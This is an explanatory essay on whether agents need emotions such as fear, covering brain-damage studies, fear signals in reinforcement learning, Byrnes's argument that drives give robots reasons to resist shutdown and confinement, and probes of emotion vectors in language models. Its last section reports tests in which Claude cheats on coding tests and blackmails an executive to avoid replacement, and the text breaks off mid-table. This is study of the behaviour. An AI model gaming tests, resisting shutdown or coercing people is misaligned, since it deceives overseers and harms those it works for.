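Damasio suspected that the weakened emotions caused the bad decisions. According to his somatic marker hypothesis, when a choice turns out badly, a person's heart, gut and muscles react, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex learns to associate that reaction with that kind of choice. When the person later considers a similar choice, this region reactivates the bodily state. Damasio calls the reactivated state a somatic marker.

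A negative marker works as an alarm and a positive one as an incentive. People quickly drop the options with negative markers and reason carefully only about the rest. They may notice a marker as a gut feeling or not notice it. The brain can also simulate the body's reaction instead of producing it, which Damasio calls the "as-if" loop.

Someone without markers would have to work out the advantages and disadvantages of every option. In a complicated situation they might never finish, or they might choose an option that anyone else would have dismissed at once, and both happened to Elliot.

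A somatic marker is much like a forecast from LeCun's critic, but it can also rule out plans before the agent simulates them in full. The robot with the tray simulated both of its plans in full before it compared their costs. An agent with thousands of possible plans could not do this and would need a quick way to discard most of them.

### The Iowa gambling task

Ordinary tests could not detect Elliot's problem. *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) introduced a card game meant to detect it. The player gets $2,000 in play money and picks cards one at a time from four decks. Every card wins some money, but some also carry a penalty. The player doesn't know the odds or that the game will end after 100 cards.

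| Deck | Win on each card | Penalties in ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | one of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | five, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | one of $250 | +$250 |

The 44 healthy players tried all the decks, favoured A and B for a while, and then moved to C and D. Nine people with damage to other parts of the brain did about as well. Elliot and a small group of patients with similar damage avoided a deck for a few turns after a large loss, as healthy players did, but they kept going back to A and B. Elliot played again a month later, the day after that and six months later, and never improved.

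Bechara and colleagues then reversed the game, so that the best decks had large immediate penalties and even larger rewards later on. The patients did badly at this version too, so the researchers concluded that the patients were insensitive to future consequences, rather than simply greedy for rewards or indifferent to punishment.

Dunn and colleagues describe one of the experiments that followed, in which researchers measured skin conductance in seven patients and 12 healthy people as they played. Both groups sweated more after a win or a loss. After a while, the healthy players also began to sweat before they took a card, and more so before a card from a risky deck. The patients never developed this response. In LeCun's terms, their evaluators still responded to wins and losses, but their critics did not predict them.

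In a 1997 experiment, researchers paused the game about every ten cards to ask ten healthy players and six patients what they thought was going on. The healthy players seemed to prefer the good decks, and to sweat before risky choices, while they still couldn't explain which decks were good. About 30% of them never worked this out but still played well. Three of the patients chose badly even after working it out.

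### What the players knew

The 1997 result became famous as evidence that unconscious emotion can guide people to good decisions. In *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, Maia and McClelland (2004) suspected that the original questions were too vague to reveal what players knew. They repeated the experiment with 20 students and asked 20 others much more specific questions, such as how they would rate each deck and how much they expected to win or lose on it.

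From the first round of questions, after 20 cards, most players in the second group could identify one of the decks that had given them the best results so far. They identified a good deck more reliably than they chose one, perhaps because they were still exploring. Almost everyone who was choosing well could also give figures that justified the choice. An unconscious marker is therefore not needed to explain their choices, though this doesn't prove that conscious knowledge guided them.

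Maia and McClelland did not measure sweating, so they could not show directly whether the knowledge or the bodily response came first. In a later exchange, however, they reported that by the 50th card at least 80% of their players knew that the $50 decks were better (Maia and McClelland, 2005). They argued that the 1997 data contained no statistically significant evidence that players sweated more before risky choices any earlier than that.

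It is also unclear what the sweating means. The bad decks have larger swings between winning and losing than the good ones, so players might sweat because the result is uncertain rather than because the deck is bad. Maia and McClelland cite an experiment by Tomb and colleagues in which the *good* decks had the larger swings. Players sweated more before choosing from those decks, but chose them anyway. Damasio's team replied that sweating might reflect a positive marker in that version and a negative one in the original. That is possible, but then players couldn't use sweating alone to decide whether to take a card, and the researchers had found no other bodily signal that could guide the choice. In De Berker's snake game, skin conductance rose with uncertainty about a shock, which gives some support to the simpler explanation that players sweat because the result is uncertain.

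### Why the patients kept choosing badly

Maia and McClelland also disputed the idea that the patients ignored the future. In the original game, any penalty comes with the card the player has just turned over, so a player who cared only about the next card (a discount factor γ of 0) would still do best with decks C and D. Those decks gain an average of $25 a card, while A and B lose an average of $25.

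They suggest instead that the patients have trouble changing a habit that used to be rewarded. Deck B gives nine wins in a row before its first penalty, so players have to unlearn an early preference. In simpler experiments, patients with this kind of damage could learn which of two choices was rewarded but struggled when the researchers switched the reward to the other choice. Some could say that the rules had changed but still kept making the old choice. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah then rearranged the cards so that the bad decks no longer looked good at the start. Patients with ventromedial damage played this version about as well as healthy people. If they had lacked the markers needed to judge the decks, they should have failed this version too.

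In *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (2005), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied that critics had misread the theory, which says that emotional signals help people make decisions, whether or not they also know the facts. They pointed to the patients who knew which decks were bad and chose them anyway. If sweating before a risky card simply came from knowing the risk, these patients should have sweated too. They added that a person needs some signal to stop in order to change a habit, and they think this signal is itself a somatic marker.

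In a different analysis, the patients' choices depended mostly on the latest result. This would mean that they gave too little weight to earlier results, rather than ignoring future consequences. For example, suppose a critic with a learning rate of 0.5 starts by valuing deck B at $0. After nine wins of $100 and then a card that pays $100 but costs $1,250, it values the deck at about −$525. If the player tries the deck again, four more wins raise the value to about $61, which is more than any card in C or D pays. With a lower learning rate, the loss would affect the critic's estimate for longer.

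In their 2005 answer, Maia and McClelland accept that a missing signal could explain the patients' choices, but they doubt that it has to involve the body. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex connects directly to the striatum, which helps select actions. Damage to the parts of the striatum that receive these connections also makes it hard to change a habit. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex separately controls sweating and heart rate, so an injury there could disrupt both choices and bodily reactions without one causing the other. They say that no existing evidence requires the somatic marker hypothesis, but they don't claim to have disproved it.

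Dunn and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They find reasonable support for the brain areas Damasio proposed, but little evidence that feedback from the body improves people's choices in the game. They call the theory elegant but say it needs more support to remain tenable.

LeCun's account doesn't depend on the outcome, because the critic module in his design doesn't need a body. A more important finding for his account is that three patients could describe the bad decks correctly and still chose them. Both sides agree that knowing the facts wasn't enough, and that the damaged region normally helps turn a prediction into a choice. They disagree about whether the missing part is an emotion or just a learned value.

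### S.M., the woman without fear

Elliot's case concerns emotional signals in general, but the case of a woman known as S.M. tests more directly whether intelligence requires fear. Urbach–Wiethe disease, a rare genetic disorder, destroyed both her amygdalae, where most learning about threats takes place. Her intelligence is in the normal range.

Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues tried to frighten S.M. (*The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear*, 2011). She had told them that she hated snakes and spiders. But when they took her to an exotic pet shop, she held a snake for about three minutes, stroked it and touched its tongue. She asked 15 times whether she could touch the larger, more dangerous snakes, and someone had to stop her from reaching for a tarantula. At a haunted house she led the way, laughed at the actors dressed as monsters and startled one by poking it in the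 head. Horror films did not scare her, although other films made her feel other emotions.

In ordinary life her fearlessness was more dangerous. A man once held a knife to her throat in a park at night, and she walked through the same park the next day. She was also threatened with a gun and nearly killed in an act of domestic violence. She lived in a poor, high-crime area, so her brain damage did not cause every threat, but she seems to have done little to avoid further ones.

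Among the human cases, S.M. comes closest to disproving the claim that intelligence needs fear. She could hold a conversation, raise children and make her own plans with almost no fear of anything around her. But she had other emotions, and presumably other predictors of good and bad outcomes. She also lived among people who could warn her or stop her from touching the tarantula.

S.M. could still be terrified. *Fear and panic in humans with bilateral amygdala damage* (Feinstein, Buzza and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which she and two identical twins with similar damage took a breath of air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which briefly makes people feel that they are suffocating. All three women panicked, compared with three of 12 people with healthy brains. S.M. waved at the mask and cried for help, and afterwards said the feeling was new to her.

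The brain can detect carbon dioxide through the chemistry of the blood, without having learned that it is dangerous. The women seem to have kept this built-in response while losing most of their ability to learn about and respond to external threats. They also lacked the bodily signs of anticipation that healthy people showed before inhaling the gas. This fits LeCun's division between a fixed evaluator and a trained critic quite well, but counts against his suggestion that the evaluator is in the amygdala. It also shows that a person can feel intense fear without an amygdala.

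### Sutskever's argument

In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the AI researcher and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever described a case much like Elliot's. He recalled reading about a man who lost his emotional processing after a stroke or an accident. The man could still speak well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made terrible financial decisions. Sutskever asked what this implied about the role of built-in emotions in making someone a "viable agent".

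Sutskever's answer was that emotions are something like a value function, the machine-learning term for what a critic computes. A chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something has gone wrong and can learn from it before the game ends. Similarly, an AI system working on a long mathematical problem could use a value function to recognise an unpromising approach long before it has an answer to check. Sutskever suggested that evolution hardcoded how emotions adjust the human value function, and that people may need this to be effective in the world. He thinks emotions work in so many situations because they are simple, though they can mislead, as hunger does when food is everywhere.

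*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the questions of whether the man really lost all emotion and whether the damage might also have affected his thinking. If the man was Elliot, the first doubt is justified, because Elliot kept some emotional responses. Elliot's case also differs from Sutskever's account in that he had a tumour rather than a stroke or an accident, and his long deliberations were about restaurants. Sutskever was speaking from memory and named nobody, so he may have meant someone else.

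The second doubt is harder to settle. Elliot's normal scores suggest that his general reasoning survived, but the difficulty with changing habits might be a problem of learning rather than emotion. Maia and McClelland note that the ventromedial region contains nearly a dozen distinct areas, and a tumour can spread across the boundaries between them. The commentary also objects that emotions are far from simple and are hard to separate from thought. For example, an intuition that a claim is false could be called an emotion or a thought.

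Sutskever's argument also combines two parts that LeCun keeps separate, the evaluator and the value function, or critic. Evolution can supply the evaluator, but an agent has to learn most of its value function. In the gambling game, the patients reacted to wins and losses but failed to anticipate them, so they appear to have lost something learned. Their case is better evidence that people need a trained critic than that they need hardcoded emotions.

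Later in the interview, Sutskever said that anything an AI can do with a value function it can do without one, just more slowly. He was talking about training, where an agent can wait for the final score and try again many times. A person choosing a business partner can't do that, so learning more slowly could ruin them.

### Losing emotion and never having had it

Elliot's case shows that a person can do well on intelligence tests and still be unable to run his own life. It doesn't show what intelligence would be like without emotion, because Elliot had 35 years of mostly normal emotional life before his illness. He could draw on what he had learned in that time when he answered questions.

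Loring and Meador describe two people whose brains were damaged in infancy. A car ran over one of them when she was 15 months old, and surgeons removed a frontal tumour from the other at three months. As adults, both stole, attacked people, neglected their children and failed to keep jobs. Unlike Elliot, they could not give sensible answers to questions about social situations, presumably because they had never learned the answers. This suggests that children need emotional signals to acquire some of the knowledge that Elliot kept. But the study covers only two people, and one of them had damage on only one side of the brain.

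Losing emotional signals can make people's decisions better or worse, depending on the problem. In their 2005 reply, Bechara and colleagues acknowledge that patients with ventromedial damage do better than healthy people on certain tasks where emotions mislead. *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making following ventromedial prefrontal cortex damage* reports a similar benefit.

All these patients also kept hunger, pain and many of their likes and dislikes, so none of them shows what would happen to a person with no evaluator at all. People with a different kind of frontal damage, to the inner surface of the lobes, may come closer. Loring and Meador describe such patients as showing little or no emotion, hardly moving or speaking, and in severe cases eating only when somebody feeds them. Those who can cooperate with an examiner may still do adequately on many tests. They seem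 to have kept much of their ability and lost most of their autonomy, as LeCun's argument would predict for an agent to which no outcome mattered. But the same injuries may also damage the brain systems that start actions, so a patient might care what happens and still be unable to act.

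## Artificial agents given drives and fear

Brain damage rarely removes just one function, so studies of patients can't show exactly what fear adds to intelligence. Artificial agents allow a cleaner test, because researchers can add one signal to a program and leave everything else unchanged. Before we credit fear with an improvement, the agent with the fear signal should outperform both the unmodified program and versions with simpler changes, such as a larger penalty for accidents.

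### Intrinsic fear

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) addresses a weakness of deep Q-networks (DQNs), which use a neural network to estimate the value of each action. Once a DQN has learned to avoid disasters, they become scarce in its training data. The network then forgets them, and the agent repeats the mistake. A larger penalty doesn't solve the problem, because the network forgets the penalty too.

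Lipton and colleagues added a second network, the fear model, which predicts the probability F that a catastrophe will follow within a set number of steps. It keeps dangerous states in a separate memory, and half of its training examples always come from there. Leaving out discounting, the DQN then adjusts its estimate for an action towards

r + max Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

Here max Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action in the next state, and λ (lambda) sets how strong the fear is.

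In one test, a player on a hill earned more reward the higher they stood, but fell off if they went too far. The plain DQN learned to stay on the hill, but later began always walking uphill and still died from time to time. Every version with the fear model stopped dying within 14 attempts. In the Atari game *Asteroids*, the fear model raised scores and reduced deaths. In *Seaquest*, it raised scores, but the agent died about as often as without it. In *Freeway*, where the player guides a chicken across a busy road, the plain DQN scored nothing in the time allowed, while the one with the fear model learned to cross.

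Lipton and colleagues also tried showing a DQN its past catastrophes more often, without a fear model, but this did not help. The fear model seems to help because its warning covers the steps before an accident. When the agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart, a warning five steps ahead came too late for it to recover, so they used 20 steps.

A DQN's value estimates already serve as a critic, so the fear model is a second critic with a protected memory. It corrects forgetting in one kind of learner. An agent that stored a separate value for every state in a table would not forget in this way, but most real problems have too many states for a table.

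Lipton and colleagues proved a limit on how much the fear can reduce an agent's reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best strategy spends a fraction ε of its time near danger, the agent's average reward falls by at most λε. With λ = 0.5, as in the Atari games, and 2% of the time spent near danger, the limit is 0.01. On the hill they used λ = 40, which would raise the limit to 0.8 for the same 2% and make the guarantee almost useless. The guarantee would also be weak for an agent whose job requires working close to danger.

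### A driver's pulse

In *Visceral Machines*, McDuff and Kapoor (2018) used human pulse measurements to reward a driving agent. Four drivers each spent about 20 minutes in a simulated maze with a pulse sensor on one finger. When a person is startled or anxious, blood leaves the fingers and the pulse wave shrinks, often before a collision. McDuff and Kapoor trained a network to predict the size of the pulse wave from the view of the road, then rewarded the agent for reaching views that should keep a person calm.

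The three tasks were driving fast, getting far from the start and reaching a goal. In all three, agents learned faster from a mixture of the task reward and the calmness reward than from the task reward alone. Agents given only the calmness reward stayed safe by hardly moving.

All the agents already lost 10 points for a collision, but that penalty came only at the moment of impact, whereas the pulse signal gave constant feedback. To check whether any constant warning would do, McDuff and Kapoor replaced the pulse signal with a reward for distance from the nearest wall. The pulse signal did better on the speed task, the only one where they made this comparison, probably because it also reflected other dangers, such as turning sharply at speed. This shows that human fear contains useful information about driving, but not that the agent needed a fear of its own, since the signal worked as an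 informative penalty.

### Survival without success

Some dangers give no feedback because they kill the agent. Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, simulated this with a task in which certain places ended the run without any penalty. They showed the agent's memory network 38 short image sequences of an approach to danger and 38 harmless ones, much as a parent might warn a child. The agent then lost reward whenever the similarity between its recent experience and the dangerous sequences passed a threshold.

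| Version | Average steps survived (maximum 150) | Average task reward |
|---|---|---|
| No fear | 115 | 0 |
| Low threshold | 129 | 0.001 |
| Middle threshold | 135 | 0.000 |
| High threshold | 108 | 0.001 |
| Fear of single images | 61 | 0.000 |

At the low and middle thresholds, the agent lived longer but almost never reached its goal. Another method, guided by an expert strategy, scored 0.769. Sanchez and colleagues partly blame their learning algorithm, which explores poorly.

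The last row comes from an older fear signal that reacted to single images. It penalised the agent slightly at every step, so the quickest way to stop the penalties was to die. An agent with a badly calibrated fear signal can therefore do worse than an agent with none.

### Fear in self-driving cars

More recent systems combine fear with a world model. In Rong, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-SAD*, a simulated car predicts several steps of traffic and calculates a fear signal from the risk of collision and the uncertainty of the prediction. Mild fear leaves a long-term driving policy in charge, while strong fear hands control to an emergency policy. Rong and colleagues removed the parts one at a time and measured how often the car got through a junction without crashing:

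| Version | Quieter junction | Busier junction |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 98.7% | 97.6% |
| Long-term policy only | 97.8% | 97.3% |
| Long-term policy without its fear cost | 96.7% | 93.6% |
| Emergency policy only | 95.3% | 93.3% |
| Emergency policy without the fear-based braking rule | 93.1% | 92.0% |
| Emergency policy without that rule or its fixed limits | 86.7% | 82.0% |

The fear cost helped the long-term policy, particularly at the busier junction. The emergency policy's results are weaker evidence for fear. Its braking rule uses a standard formula, v²/2(d − d₀), where v is the speed at which the car is closing on another, d is the distance between them and d₀ is the smallest safe gap. A car closing at 10 metres per second from 30 metres away, with a safe gap of 5 metres, has to slow by 2 metres per second every second. Few people would call this fear, and removing the rule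 made only a small difference. The big drop in performance came when Rong and colleagues also removed fixed limits on steering and acceleration, which do not respond to danger.

Switching between policies improved speed more than safety. At the busier junction, the full system took 22.3 seconds on average, compared with 29.8 for the long-term policy alone, and the two crashed about equally often. This is some evidence for Goldenberg and Gross's wider kind of emotion, which changes how the whole agent works.

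Other designs did nearly as well without an explicit fear signal. At a still busier junction, Rong and colleagues' car succeeded in 97.1% of runs, compared with 96.7% for SafeAuto, a driving system built on a language model that checks its actions against traffic rules. The difference is about two runs in 450, though SafeAuto was slower and kept further from other cars.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, define fear as

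F = βc + (1 − β)σ

where c is the predicted chance of an accident, σ (sigma) is the world model's uncertainty and β (beta) sets their relative weight. With β = 0.5, a 10% chance of an accident with an uncertainty of 0.5 is exactly as frightening as a 50% chance with an uncertainty of 0.1. In either case F is 0.3. This gives uncertainty the role that LeCun gave it in 2019, except that a certain accident also counts.

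Hu and colleagues intend σ to measure the model's ignorance. But they calculate it by averaging the spread of outcomes that each of several models predicts, so it could stay large for an event that is random but well understood. Disagreement between the models would be a better measure of ignorance.

When F passes a threshold, an expert takes over the car and the agent learns from the expert's actions. Hu and colleagues tested their agent on 100 unfamiliar traffic scenes from the self-driving company Waymo, altered to make them more dangerous. It completed 79.6% of them, compared with 63.8% for an earlier fear-inspired agent and 46.8% for a standard agent. Fear may not explain all of these differences, because the earlier agent also had a learned model that the standard one lacked, and Hu and colleagues' agent also learned from the expert.

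Tests with a small wheeled robot give a rough idea of how much human lessons matter. In 80 trials each, the fear-guided robot always reached its goal, a robot that learned from human demonstrations and corrections without a fear signal succeeded 70 times, and a standard learner succeeded 47 times. Teaching could therefore explain most of the improvement, though fear may have helped the robot ask for lessons at the right moments.

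None of these experiments compares fear with a risk-sensitive objective such as CVaR, which makes an agent plan for its worst outcomes. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) notes that risk-sensitive learning includes uncertainty in the value of an action but doesn't use it to change the agent's goals or how fast it learns. Such an objective also doesn't by itself call an expert or switch policies, as a fear signal can. The experiments support adding this mechanism more than they support calling it fear, since engineers could build it under another name.

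### Letting fear evolve

Engineers chose the fear signals in all these systems. *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025) used simulated evolution instead. Up to 450 prey and 50 predators shared a flat world. Each animal had four weights that set how rewarding it found eating, moving, seeing prey and seeing predators, and its offspring inherited these weights with random changes. The weights were near zero in the first generation. Every newborn learned its behaviour from scratch by reinforcement learning.

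A negative weight on seeing predators works like an innate fear, or in LeCun's terms, a fixed part of the intrinsic cost. It can make a prey animal avoid predators before it has ever been attacked, which is useful because the animal can't learn from an attack that kills it.

The first version of the paper reported that fear evolved only after prey had come to find one another rewarding, which led them to form groups. The revised version drops that claim and reports that fear of predators generally evolved, although in two of the five runs prey that liked seeing predators were more common. This liking may have been useful, because in the first set of simulations some prey followed predators from behind, where the predators couldn't see them.

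Fear was more common when the predators hunted better and less common when food was plentiful. When Kanagawa and Doya replaced the predators with fixed pitfalls, fear did not evolve in any run. Food near the pitfalls went uneaten, so agents attracted to them ate better, and some survived three or four falls. Innate fear apparently helps when a danger is mobile, deadly and common enough, but this is far from showing that intelligence requires it. The simulated animals were very simple, and might have evolved differently if they could have warned each other.

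### Curiosity

Fear tells an agent where not to go, but Sanchez's agent also needed a reason to look for its goal. As Lipton and colleagues note, researchers have mostly used internal rewards to encourage exploration, sometimes under the name of curiosity. A common method is to reward the agent for the error in its world model's predictions:

curiosity = distance between the predicted next state and the actual one

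Suppose a building has a hundred rooms and only one contains a reward. Until the agent finds it, the agent receives no ordinary reward and the critic has nothing to learn. With curiosity, each unfamiliar room is rewarding until the world model can predict its contents. The reward then fades and the agent moves on. The weakness is that some things never become predictable. An agent that found a television showing random static might watch it forever, unless its designers rewarded improvement in its predictions instead of prediction error.

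Hu and colleagues use the same prediction error for the opposite purpose. When the error is high, their agent lowers its threshold for fear and calls the expert sooner. Curiosity is probably useful in tasks where rewards are rare, and it doesn't require fear.

### Bodies that need looking after

In 2019 Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed machines with vulnerable bodies, which would have to keep their internal conditions within safe limits to go on working. They expected such machines to have something equivalent to feelings and to cope better with a range of environments. According to *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024), a body is vulnerable if the agent finds it harder to look after itself as its condition gets worse. For example, a robot would be vulnerable in this sense if a low battery made it walk more slowly to the charger.

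Simulated agents of this kind are usually rewarded for returning to a set point, as in Keramati and Gutkin's model. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) tested whether such agents would help each other. Some agents could observe a partner's internal condition, while for others the partner's condition directly affected their own. Only the second group helped, so knowing that a partner was in need was not enough to motivate an agent. But the experiment wasn't designed to test whether a vulnerable body makes an agent more capable.

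There is little other evidence on ability. Li and colleagues describe iCub robots with battery sensors that moved less often and more cautiously as their power ran down, although nobody had programmed them to be anxious. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites work in which each bodily need had its own learner and the learners competed to choose the next action, which helped agents explore and adapt in changing environments. That result concerns how to organise several drives in agents whose tasks consist of meeting them, whereas a machine that plays chess or proves theorems has no such needs.

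### Byrnes's objection

Drives might make agents harder to control, even if they also make them more capable. Steven Byrnes, who shares LeCun's division between a fixed evaluator and a learned critic, argues that LeCun's design leaves this problem unsolved. A robot with a drive like hunger has a reason to secure its power supply and to stop anyone who might cut off the power. One that avoids pain has a reason to prevent people from damaging it, and a curious one has a reason to resist confinement. Robots could act on these reasons without being hostile, as long as they could see that people might get in the way.

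Removing those three drives would not be enough. Byrnes thinks that an agent may need curiosity to work at all, and that ordinary goals create the same difficulty. For example, an agent that badly wants to design a better solar cell also has reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Treating the agent well might not help either, because kind treatment works on most people through other motives, such as friendship, which somebody would have to build into the agent.

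LeCun suggests drives that would make an agent enjoy human company and approval, but only in a few phrases. Byrnes guesses that people might build these drives by labelling videos according to how well the humans in them are doing, then making a network trained on the labels a fixed part of the intrinsic cost. Byrnes expects this to fail in two ways. The network could give a high score to a situation that no labeller had imagined, such as people so heavily drugged that they thank the robot all day. The critic could also misjudge an unusual plan. A planner would tend to find these mistakes because it searches for the plans with the best scores.

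Byrnes suspects that the human equivalent would fit into a few hundred or a few thousand lines of code, but nobody knows what that code is. *Social drives 1*, an essay on an innate "sympathy reward", suggests that it is hard to find because innate drives tend to respond to things like hormonal signals, which need not match any familiar idea. A wish for world peace is a learned desire that such drives produce indirectly, so a designer can't simply write it into the evaluator.

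The agents that shared a partner's condition offer one possible starting point. But sharing a few bodily measurements would make an agent care about those measurements, which it could hold at good levels by keeping people well fed and locked up.

### LeCun's guardrails

LeCun answers such worries by arguing that people would choose the agent's objectives. The agent would search only for actions that meet both its task objective and its guardrails, and learning couldn't make it drift from the guardrails because they are fixed.

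This is most convincing for hazards that a sensor can measure. Rong and colleagues' fixed limits on steering and acceleration are guardrails of this sort, and they prevented many crashes. But to follow a rule against manipulating people, the agent would need to learn what counts as manipulation, and its judgement would have the same kinds of error that Byrnes describes. Also, if a fixed evaluator takes its input from a world model that keeps learning, the meaning of that input can change, so the evaluator's effect may not stay fixed.

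Byrnes's argument also has a gap, because whether hunger and pain make an agent resist being switched off depends on how its designer scores being off. LeCun's agent tries to keep its discomfort low, and an agent that is off might have none. Sanchez's agent with the constant penalty chose to end its run for much the same reason. The argument works better for curiosity and unfinished tasks, which give an agent something to lose. But it still assumes that the agent can foresee human interference and plan around it, which none of the agents in these experiments could do.

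Still, Byrnes has the stronger case on the central point. Guardrails give people control only if someone can specify them correctly, because keeping objectives fixed also preserves any mistakes in them. LeCun has not shown how to write correct guardrails for anything as complicated as kindness.

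## Language models: high ability without built-in bodily drives

Unlike those simulated agents, which had drives but little ability, large language models are highly capable, but nobody has given them hunger, pain or a body. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's model, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). A computer can check every step of the proof, and several independent checks confirmed it.

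Models can also do long jobs without help. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures this by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR reported time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026). The figure had been about an hour in March 2025.

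An agent therefore doesn't need bodily drives of its own to do mathematics or programming at an expert level. This doesn't refute LeCun, who never said that an agent's drives had to concern a body. The models also learned from text by people who do have such drives. A model is first trained to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people, so it can learn that flames hurt from what people wrote after burning themselves.

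Developers then train the model with rewards, for example by checking its answers to mathematical problems. The checker is a kind of evaluator, but it is outside the model and usually doesn't run when people use the finished product. But the model may have learned during training to predict the checker's results. That would give it something like a critic, which researchers can look for.

### Neurons that predict success

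In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) searched several fairly small, publicly downloadable models for a reward subsystem. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the value of an unfinished answer is the chance that the model will get it right.

As a model reads a problem, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Xu and colleagues call each position in the list a neuron. They trained a small separate network, called a probe, to predict value from one layer's list, using prediction errors much as a critic does. They then disconnected the neurons that the probe relied on least. With less than 1% of the neurons left, the probe predicted value about as well as it had with all of them, even before the model started writing its answer. They named the remaining ones value neurons.

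The predictions are better than chance but rough. In pairs of one problem that a model would solve and one that it would fail, value neurons ranked the solvable problem higher 67% of the time, averaged over four models and two sets of problems. The models' own stated confidence did so 52% of the time, where chance is 50%. But ranking the problems by length alone gave 62%, and in one model length did better than the value neurons. These neurons may therefore partly encode how hard a problem looks.

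To find neurons that encode prediction errors, Xu and colleagues divided the models' answers into paragraphs. After each paragraph, they had the model finish the answer several times and counted how often it succeeded. If 2 of 10 attempts succeed after one paragraph and 8 of 10 after the next, the second paragraph has a prediction error of about +0.6. They then trained another probe to predict these errors, and again a few neurons were enough.

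One of these "dopamine neurons" became very active when the model found a key step and went quiet where the model made a mistake. Sutskever expected a value function to give this kind of early warning. The overall match was looser than this example suggests. In one model, the rank correlation between predicted and actual errors averaged 0.28 across all layers (1 would be perfect).

Xu and colleagues then tested whether a model's performance depends on its value neurons. The model initially solved 75% of a set of mathematics problems. When they zeroed the top 1% of value neurons in a single layer, its score fell to between 1% and 37%, depending on the layer. Doing the same to random neurons made almost no difference. Zeroing value neurons also had little effect on questions that only required recalling a fact.

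This doesn't prove that the neurons matter because they predict reward. Small disturbances have more room to build up in a mathematical solution, which can run to hundreds of words, than in a fact, which takes only a few. Xu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. The neurons they selected may overlap with ones that are unusually active for other reasons, and a probe trained on different answers might select different neurons. They thank Nell Watson for an independent replication with a plan registered in advance, but they don't report what it found.

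The comparison with dopamine applies only to what the signals compute, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. Dopamine helps an animal learn from its errors, whereas the connections in a language model normally stay fixed while it answers. The signal can still help choose between versions of a text. When the researchers had three models write four versions of each paragraph and kept the version that the error probe rated highest, accuracy averaged 72%, compared with 66% for a random choice. But the researchers' program chose the version, so the result doesn't show that a model uses the signal this way by itself.

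### A vector for fear

Few people would call a forecast of a wrong answer an emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues searched for emotions by name. They listed 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless", and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each, twelve on each of 100 topics. Every story had a character who felt the emotion, but the instructions banned the word itself and its direct synonyms. The researchers fed the stories back into the model, recorded its internal activity and averaged it for each emotion. Then, for fear,

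"afraid" vector = average activity for "afraid" stories − average activity for all emotions

The researchers also removed patterns that varied in unemotional conversations. The resulting vector is a direction in the model's activity. They can measure how strongly the activity points that way, or add some of the vector while the model works, which they call steering.

Detecting the emotion in a story shows little by itself, because a frightening story uses distinctive words even if "fear" is not among them. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tested detection with fixed word vectors, which record only which words tend to appear near each other. The test used 709 stories about 12 emotions from an independent attempt to repeat Anthropic's method with a different model. Averaging the vectors of all the words in a story identified its emotion 41 to 51% of the time, compared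 with about 8% for guessing.

In one prompt, a user mentions taking Tylenol, a brand of paracetamol, for back pain. Sofroniew and colleagues changed only the number giving the dose. As the dose rose from safe to life-threatening, the "afraid" vector became more active just before Claude's reply, and the "calm" vector became less active. Vocabulary can't explain these changes, because the rest of the prompt stayed the same.

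In another version, the user feels great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams and asks for help getting more. The higher dose activated the "terrified" vector. A clear difference between the doses appeared only in the model's later layers, which combine the number with its context, so the response seems to reflect the danger rather than the text's cheerful mood.

Claude's response comes before the harm, as fear does in LeCun's account. But the overdose threatens the user, not Claude, so "concern" might be a better word than "fear".

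The vectors also affect what Claude says it prefers. The researchers wrote 64 activities, asked Claude to choose one from every pair, and turned the choices into Elo ratings like those of chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, putting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Ratings tended to be higher for activities that activated the "blissful" vector and lower for those that activated the "hostile" one.

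To test whether the vectors cause these preferences, the researchers steered Claude while it read half of the activities. Steering with the "blissful" vector raised their ratings by 212 points on average, and steering with the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual chess scale, a player who gains 212 points on an equal opponent would win about 77% of the time.

### Desperation and calm

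Sofroniew and colleagues also tested whether emotion vectors could cause misconduct. In one set of tests, Claude had to write programs to meet requirements that could not be met without cheating. It could admit this or cheat, for example by writing code that worked only for the test cases. In another test, Claude played an email assistant that learns that a new system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. They used an early version of the model for this test because the released version too often recognised that it was being tested.

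The table shows how often Claude cheated or resorted to blackmail. Steering strength is relative to the typical size of the model's activity.

| Test | Strength | No steering | More "desperate" | Less "desperate" | More "calm" | Less "calm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
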